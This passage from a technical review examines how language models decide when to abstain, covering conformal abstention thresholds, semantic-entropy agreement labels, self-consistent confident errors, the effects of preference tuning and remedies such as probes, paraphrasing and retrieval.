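On TriviaQA, for example, TruthRL's version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 72.7% of the questions and got 16.2% of those wrong, compared with 22.1% for the check. Better answers lowered TruthRL's error rate by 6.1 points, and slightly worse choices of which questions to decline raised it by 0.2. TruthRL's models had learned to answer better, but they were no better at choosing what to decline than semantic entropy with ten samples. Over all nine combinations of model and dataset, $G_{\text{dis}}$ averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6%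 for semantic entropy.

The last two columns follow from this finding. The researchers trained each model only to answer correctly, using reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 or −1, and used a separate score to decide when to abstain. With semantic entropy as the score, this did about as well as TruthRL over three settings of its abstention reward. With a probe trained on correctness, the error rate was 1.5 points lower on average. However, accuracy training can damage the agreement signal. At R-Tuning's coverage, it raised Llama's error rate on TriviaQA from 7.1% to 9.7% when semantic entropy was used to choose which questions to answer.

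This is a strong case against training models to abstain when gold answers are available, but a weaker one against agreement labels. The R-Tuning in the table used gold labels, and no model in the comparison was trained on agreement. Accuracy training and the probe also need gold answers, so a developer without them could use only the check on the original model. The results for that check may look slightly too good, because the paper leaves out any question on which one of the methods produced an unusable reply, and the original models produced most of those replies.

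### Moving the threshold after training

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* found that, for models trained with TruthRL, coverage varied by less than five points between abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 in eight of nine settings. By the earlier formula, raising the reward that much should have raised the threshold for answering from a 25% chance of being right to 75%. Qwen2.5's coverage on TriviaQA was 73.9% with the lower reward and 72.7% with the higher one. When abstaining was penalized as much as a wrong answer (a reward of −1), the models answered nearly everything. Raising the reward to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, and further increases changed it little.

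The threshold for declining is hard to change mainly in models that learn to write "I don't know" in place of an answer, as Tjandra and colleagues' models do. A developer can add an outside check that makes these models answer fewer questions, but not more, because they write no answer when they decline. R-Tuning's models write an answer before "sure" or "unsure", so a developer can set a cut-off on the probability of "sure".

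### Setting a limit on errors

Conformal abstention chooses the threshold from a limit on errors. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, score a standard answer by how many of ten extra samples match it. They use $n$ calibration questions with gold answers and count the questions $E(\lambda)$ that the model would answer wrongly if it required at least $\lambda$ matches. They then pick the lowest $\lambda$ for which

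$$\frac{E(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit. With 800 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, the threshold may let through at most 79 wrong answers.

The method assumes that the calibration questions and the next user question are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Suppose a threshold were chosen using all $n+1$ questions so that at most $\alpha(n+1)$ of them got wrong answers. The chance that the new question is one of those would then be at most $\alpha$. Whether the new answer is right is unknown, so the rule counts it as wrong, which is the reason for the +1. Counting it as wrong can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never adds wrong answers.

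The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the error rate can exceed the limit with an unlucky set. It also depends on the grader marking answers correctly. Most importantly, it limits the chance of a wrong answer across all questions, including those on which the model abstains, so a model that always abstains meets any such limit, as *Pause and Reflect* points out.

The TriviaQA experiment with Gemini Pro shows that this can be of little use to users. Counting matches led the model to decline 14% of the questions under a 20% limit and all of them under a 10% limit. Even requiring ten matches out of ten did not meet the 10% limit, so at least 80 of the 800 calibration answers must have been marked wrong despite unanimous agreement.

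A finer score, in which the language model estimates the number of matches, avoided this collapse. With the 20% limit, Gemini declined 11.5% of the questions and answered 14.2% wrongly, so about 16% of its answers were wrong. With the 10% limit, it declined 65.3% and answered 7.1% wrongly, so about 20% of its answers were wrong, roughly the same as when it declined almost nothing. Gemini met the stricter limit by answering fewer questions, and the answers it still gave were no more reliable.

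Checking agreement worked much better on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. With a 5% limit and 3,200 calibration questions, counting matches left about 2.5% of the answers wrong, compared with about 12% when the model answered nearly everything.

Users care more about the error rate among the answers they receive. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, therefore set the share of questions to answer and give a lower bound on accuracy among them:

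$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) \ge \frac{\text{share of right answers kept}}{\text{share answered} + 1/(n+1)} \times \text{calibration accuracy}.$$

Their argument requires scores without ties, which a count of ten matches doesn't provide. It also assumes that accuracy on the calibration set equals the model's true accuracy, but with 500 questions the two can easily differ by four percentage points.

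Limiting this error rate directly is harder because a stricter threshold can raise it, as happened with Gemini. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which an earlier method exceeds its limit for this reason. The paper's own method starts from a threshold shown to be safe on separate data and relaxes it by a small, provable amount. That amount depends on a margin, which is the share of questions answered times the gap between the limit and the error rate. If a model answers 60% of questions and gets 8% of those wrong, and the limit is 10%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. With 1,000 calibration questions, the less conservative of the paper's two bounds would then let the model answer at most seven more of them. The guarantee still holds only on average over calibration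 sets and still requires gold answers.

### When does training pay for itself?

To compare costs, take one short answer as the unit. Checking a user's question takes ten extra answers. Labelling a training question takes eleven, including the standard answer. A training step uses roughly three times as much computation as reading the same text, so one pass over a training example costs about three units. If a developer labels $L$ questions and trains $m$ models for one pass each, the number of user questions at which training breaks even is

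$$N = \frac{11L + 3mL}{10}.$$

For 2,000 labelled questions and one model, the break-even point is 2,800 user questions. It rises to about 8,000 if the developer trains nine models to choose among nine thresholds and tests each on 500 questions. Zhang and colleagues labelled 5,575 ParaRel questions with ten samples each and needed no standard answers, so their break-even point is about 7,200.

Comparing the samples' meanings adds the same amount of compute per question to both methods, so a judge that uses a lot of compute lowers each of these figures towards the number of questions labelled. Stopping sampling early on clear questions raises them. If the check needs 41% fewer samples, as Ciosek and colleagues reported, 2,800 becomes about 4,700. Gold answers for setting the threshold hardly affect the comparison, since both methods need them.

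At the earlier upper estimate of $32 per 20,000 short answers, checking a million questions with ten answers each costs $16,000, while labelling and training nine models costs about $130. Staff time can matter more than either. If training takes an engineer 40 extra hours at $100 an hour, that $4,000 would pay for checking 250,000 questions. A busy service reaches that number quickly, but a specialist tool with a few hundred questions a week may never reach it. A probe avoids most of the running cost and keeps the threshold adjustable.

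These figures apply to one version of the model, and a new version may need new labels and training.

### When the model changes

Suppose 350 of 1,000 questions have the target "I don't know", and the model then learns the answers to 100 of them in an update. Training the updated model on the old data would teach it to decline those 100 questions. The "answer" targets also go out of date, because they contain the old model's answers, including any mistakes the update corrected.

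Training for abstention can itself make labels stale, as Gao and colleagues objected. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) tracks this by recording whether each question was right, wrong or refused before and after training. In its made-up example, a model starts by answering 50 of 100 questions correctly. After training, it still gets 30 of those 50 right, but gets 10 wrong and refuses 10. Labels made before training would still mark the 10 questions it now gets wrong as "answer".

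Later training can also weaken abstention that a model has already learned. *AbstentionBench* tested successive versions of Tülu 3, a series of open models, and found that abstention got worse after reinforcement learning on maths and instruction-following. Developers who add abstention training before such a stage should retest abstention afterwards.

Gold answers can be reused after a model update, although someone must compare them with the new model's answers. Agreement labels require fresh samples, which cost only about $35 for 2,000 short questions. A developer could first resample 200 questions and relabel the rest only if many labels have changed.

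Answer-time checking always uses samples from the current model, so its scores stay up to date, but its threshold may become outdated. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) changed only the temperature or numerical precision of eight small models after calibration. It tested sets of candidate answers designed to include the right one 90% of the time, rather than abstention. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration, and 63.9% on average when they did not. The effect varied in size between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets too cautious instead. A developer who compresses a model to save memory should therefore recalibrate the threshold, even without further training.

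## What happens on questions the model gets wrong every time?

Agreement labels fail most completely when a model keeps repeating one mistake. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 97% of its samples and Melbourne in the other 3%. With an entropy threshold of 0.50, labelling and training go like this:

1. The model answers ten times. At least nine of the answers are Sydney with probability 96.5%.
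2. The semantic entropy is then 0 or 0.33, which is below the threshold.
3. The question gets the label "answer".
4. The training target is the model's own standard answer, so fine-tuning makes "Sydney" more probable.

Drawing more samples adds no information about whether Sydney is the right answer, and it makes the wrong label more likely. With twenty samples, the chance of an "answer" label rises to 99.7%, because a larger sample gives a better estimate of how often the model names Sydney.

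Fine-tuning most strongly reinforces wrong answers that the model does not yet give consistently. For a one-token answer with probability $p$, the loss pushes up the answer's raw score in proportion to $1-p$. A wrong answer with probability 0.97 barely moves, but one with probability 0.7 gets a push ten times as strong if it passes the threshold. After training, that answer may appear in nearly every sample, and a second round of labelling would no longer detect the error.

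In the invented set of 1,000 questions, all 150 consistent errors remain after training on agreement labels, and checking agreement again when users ask questions would catch none of them.

### How often does it happen?

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all match it. They counted such errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and the science questions in SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Checking for agreement therefore misses a larger share of mistakes as models grow.

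The low temperature inflates these counts. If the model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.9 at temperature 1 and a single other answer otherwise, 15 samples all agree 83% of the time at temperature 0.5, compared with 21% at temperature 1.

Tan and colleagues then tested whether they could use various scores to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the scores' AUROCs, averaged over both datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The probes are small neural networks trained on gold labels from the other dataset.

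| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy does worse than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors because some correct answers vary more across samples than these errors do. If every such error had zero entropy, the AUROC would be half the share of correct answers that also had zero entropy, so it could never exceed 0.5.

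In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five instruction-tuned models 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA and counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. These made up 2.5% to 9.3% of all questions, depending on the model. Repeated sampling reproduced the same false answer in 68.4% of these cases, which suggests that models made confident and consistent errors on roughly 2% to 6% of the questions. Consistent errors are probably more common than this, because a model can repeat a wrong answer in different wordings that each have too low a probability to be counted.

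Asaria and colleagues, whose labels based on token probability performed about as well as gold labels, report that a much higher share, 36% of all items, were answered wrongly but too confidently for their score to flag. But multiplying coverage by error rate in their main comparison gives wrong answers on only 2% to 7% of questions, so the 36% must come from a different threshold, which the paper does not specify. The 36% figure is also based on confidence in a single answer, not agreement among samples.

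Consistent errors are especially common on questions chosen to provoke them, such as the 817 in TruthfulQA, which invite popular misconceptions. Cho and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 there with Qwen2-7B and 0.55 to 0.60 across four models, while probes trained on hidden states with gold labels reached 0.80 to 0.94. The comparison favours the probes because they judged correct and incorrect answers supplied by the dataset. Semantic entropy describes a question as a whole, so it is poorly suited to telling apart two answers to the same question. The large advantage of hidden states was specific to misconceptions. On three ordinary datasets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true worked about as well as reading its hidden states.

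### Confident errors on facts the model knows

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) used the method already described for *HACK*. They took questions a model reliably answered correctly and asked them in another setting, such as a message from a child working on a school project. Between 10% and 40% of the resulting errors came with high certainty.

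*HACK*, the later study by Simhi and colleagues, used 56 everyday prompts and found a similar range, 9% to 43%. Measured by semantic entropy alone, Mistral-7B's share on TriviaQA was 11% for the base model and 23% for the instruction-tuned one. On Natural Questions, the shares were 20% and 31%.

These are percentages of errors that the researchers provoked on facts the model knew, so they don't show how often a model is confidently wrong in normal use. They also exclude cases like Sydney, where no prompt reliably gets the right answer from the model.

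These errors affect the trained model differently from ordinary label noise because the label is correct. When the labeller asks the question plainly, the model gets it right every time, so the labeller marks it "answer". The model gets it wrong only when a user asks in another way. Checking agreement at that point may not help, because the samples can all repeat the same mistake. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, abstaining when samples varied missed more of these errors than abstaining on token probability or on entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning.

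### Where consistent errors come from

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not that text is true. If "Sydney" follows "the capital of Australia is" in 95% of the passages where that phrase appears, the loss is lowest when the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.95. This is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 5% of the answers with a majority fraction of 0.95 are wrong, and these can all be popular misconceptions.

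Outdated training text has the same effect as incorrect text. A model trained before an election may name the previous president in every sample, because nothing in its training data shows that the answer has changed.

Some consistent errors are not popular beliefs. Huang and colleagues found confident errors concentrated on fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Agreement labels rely on the assumption that a model's answers scatter on such subjects. In base models they mostly do, with low probabilities for unfamiliar names, but instruction-tuned models often give an invented answer a probability above 0.95.

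The exact mix of causes behind these consistent errors is unknown. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training contribute, but they leave controlled experiments to future work.

### Does preference tuning make models overconfident?

Huang and colleagues found that each of their instruction-tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many high-confidence errors as its base version. High-confidence correct answers also became more common, so the share of confident answers that were wrong is a more useful measure. That share, calculated from the published counts, rose from 3–4% in the base models to 11–26% in the tuned ones.

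The chat format explains only part of the increase in confident errors. The tuned Mistral-7B made 1,630 with the usual chat format and 864 with the same bare prompts as its base model, which made 63. The rest of the increase must come from changes to the weights.

Direct preference optimisation, the training on pairs of texts described earlier, could cause this because widening the gap between the preferred and rejected replies always lowers the loss, however strongly the model already favours the preferred one. If a pair concerns a fact the model never learned, training can still raise the preferred reply's probability without teaching the model why it is right. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) extends the argument to reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO. These repeatedly reinforce replies with even a small advantage, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model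 to match the frequencies in its data.

But the experiments do not show that preference optimisation causes most of the overconfidence. Huang and colleagues started with an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B that already made 1,615 confident errors. One pass of preference optimisation raised the count to only 1,630. The count reached 2,409 after eight passes, which is far more training than usual. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth.

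In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured the share of TruthfulQA questions on which ten samples formed a single cluster. It was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the instruction-tuned version. To find which training stage was responsible, Liu followed a Mistral-based model through training. The share rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after preference optimisation. Tülu 3 ended at only 0.5%, despite training with both preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Liu concludes that preference optimisation drives the collapse and that its severity depends on the training recipe. The evidence for the second claim is stronger, because the Mistral results don't explain a figure as high as Qwen3's. These shares are not error rates, since a single cluster can also hold a correct answer.

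Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on tuned ones. This drop does not hold for all tuned models, since semantic entropy averaged 0.79 on those tested by Farquhar and colleagues. The 0.51 may come mainly from high-confidence answers, where little variation remains.

Anyone making abstention labels can sample from the base model, before any preference tuning. Liu proposes this for methods that train a model to predict how much its answers vary. It requires no gold answers or extra samples, but the base model's knowledge may differ from the tuned model's, and it often needs worked examples in the prompt to answer in a consistent format. Developers who run the preference training themselves can also limit the gap it creates. When Huang and colleagues did this, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes instead of 2,409,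 and accuracy stayed at 47.6% instead of falling to 43.8%.

Supervised fine-tuning can restore calibration afterwards. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on seven tasks and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.163 to 0.034. For maths and trivia, they trained only on the model's own correct answers, which requires gold answers to identify them. Semantic-entropy tuning keeps whatever the model repeats, right or wrong, so we can't expect it to have the same effect.

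### Asking the question in other words

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, re-asking the questions with paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings. The table uses ten paraphrases to classify the questions each model initially got wrong. In the last column, one of the instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

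| Result of re-asking | No invitation | With invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, never uncertain | 36% | 4% |
| Never right, uncertain at least once | 2% | 32% |

Kim and colleagues call the errors in the middle row confabulations, but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. If a model gives an engraver's birthplace as Naples, then Rome, then Berlin, and never gives the right city under any phrasing, the error is a confabulation by both definitions. If it always answers Sydney for the capital of Australia, only Kim and colleagues would call the error a confabulation. The wrong answers in their 36% may differ between samples, so that figure is not the share of errors that agreement would miss.

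Existing detectors have trouble with questions the model gets wrong every time. Seven uncertainty-based methods missed an average of 34% of these errors when the models weren't invited to say "I don't know". When the models were invited to, few of these errors remained, and the methods missed an average of 50% of them. The standard deviation across methods was 26 percentage points without the invitation and 34 with it, so the averages are a poor guide to how any one detector performs.

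A labeller could take one sample from each of ten phrasings instead of ten samples from one phrasing. This requires the same number of answers plus the paraphrases, which a language model can write, and the labels can still be made without reference answers. Ten paraphrases were enough for Kim and colleagues to get fairly stable classifications.

The method should catch many errors that depend on wording. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared which facts a model knew but still got confidently wrong under different everyday prompts. On Natural Questions, with confidence measured by semantic entropy, 13% to 27% of the facts affected under at least one of two prompt settings were affected under both. So most of these errors disappeared or became less certain when the setting changed.

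Rewording is less likely to expose an error such as Sydney, which the model learned from many differently worded texts. It also doesn't usually identify the right answer. On the questions that at least one paraphrase corrected, the median share of paraphrases that gave the right answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, so a majority vote would still get the typical question wrong. Variation in the answers is useful only as a reason to label the question "I don't know", and that rule may also discard correct answers that are sensitive to wording.

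In the table, inviting uncertainty moved most of the questions that the model had never answered correctly or with uncertainty into the uncertain group. This looks even more promising, but a single uncertain reply was enough to move a question, and the table does not show how often the model would also reply with uncertainty to questions it can answer correctly. When Huang and colleagues instructed Llama-3-8B-Instruct to express uncertainty, confident errors fell by 5.6%, but the model kept only 65% of its correct answers.

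### Asking a different model

Two models trained on different data should share fewer mistakes than two samples from one model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

Suppose a labeller applied this to the invented set and marked a question "I don't know" whenever the second model did not consistently give the same answer. About 14 of the 150 consistent errors would remain. If the second model also failed to match 10% of the 500 consistent and correct answers, 450 would remain. Accuracy on answered questions would rise from 77% to 97%, but coverage would fall from 65% to 46%. A weaker second model would disagree with more correct answers and reduce coverage further.

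The second model only needs to answer the questions on which the first model's samples agree. It should answer each one several times, because a single sample may match the first model's error by chance. The method uses no gold answers, but its labels aren't strictly reference-free, since they depend on what another model knows. It also can't reliably catch misconceptions that are widespread on the web, because both models probably learned them.

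### Reading the hidden states

Probes trained on correctness are the best-tested way to detect self-consistent errors within a single model. When tested on a new dataset, the probes in the earlier table had an average AUROC of 0.75 on these errors, compared with 0.46 for semantic entropy. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues got slightly better results on confident errors by making them 65% of the probe's training examples.

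Combining this probe with one on a second model's hidden states raised the average to 0.83. The second model processes the first model's answer without generating anything, so this adds only one pass per question. Part of the improvement may come from using a model with more knowledge. When Tan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to check answers from Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the best combination did not use the smaller model's hidden states.

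All these probes require gold answers for training. A semantic entropy probe avoids this, but it learns to give consistent errors a low score. Cho and colleagues also tested contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction that separates opposing answers without labels for which are correct. On TruthfulQA it reached an AUROC of 0.85 with Mistral-7B and 0.80 with Qwen2-7B, far above semantic entropy, but was close to chance with the smallest GPT-2. It is the most interesting option for training without gold answers. However, the dataset supplied the opposing answers in this test, and someone still has to determine which end of the direction means "true".

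### Looking up the answer

A search can reveal a mistake that every sample repeats. If the samples all give Sydney as the capital of Australia but a retrieved page gives Canberra, a language model can compare the two and either change the label to "I don't know" or replace the training target with the right answer. This requires one search and one comparison for each question on which the samples agree, and the labels then depend on outside text.

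How much a search helps depends on whether it finds the missing fact. In Kim and colleagues' tests, methods that use external knowledge corrected only about 20% of the errors that no rewording could fix.

Searching only when the model seems unsure saves money but may skip the questions it gets wrong every time. Xie and colleagues searched on 58% of TriviaQA questions, chosen by the model's own confidence, and obtained 95% of the accuracy gain available from searching. Searching only when the samples disagree would miss all the consistent errors. A labeller should therefore search when the samples agree, since questions with scattered answers already get "I don't know".

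### Checking a few answers by hand

To estimate how serious the problem is, the labeller can have someone check a small random sample of the questions marked "answer", using gold answers. In the invented set, the model gets 150 of the 650 such questions wrong, or 23%. Checking 200 would estimate this share to within about six percentage points. At the earlier rate of five minutes per question and $60 an hour, the audit would cost $1,000.

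The audit fixes only the errors it finds, which would be about 46 in this case. Changing the entropy threshold cannot remove the others, because a consistent error has the same entropy as a consistent correct answer. But the audit's results can show which topics have the most errors. If most of the errors are about recent events, for example, the labeller could remove those questions or pay for gold answers on that topic alone.

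The checked answers could also be used to train a simple probe. Cho and colleagues classified answers by whether the model's hidden states were closer to the average for correct answers or for incorrect ones. On GPT-2, the AUROC was 0.69 with 25 labelled examples and 0.76 with 100. On the larger Qwen2-7B, it was 0.91 with 400. Those tests used supplied answers from the same dataset. Probes trained on one dataset often fail on another, so the audit should cover every kind of question in the training set. No published experiment seems to have used such an audit to correct agreement labels and then measured how well the trained model abstains.
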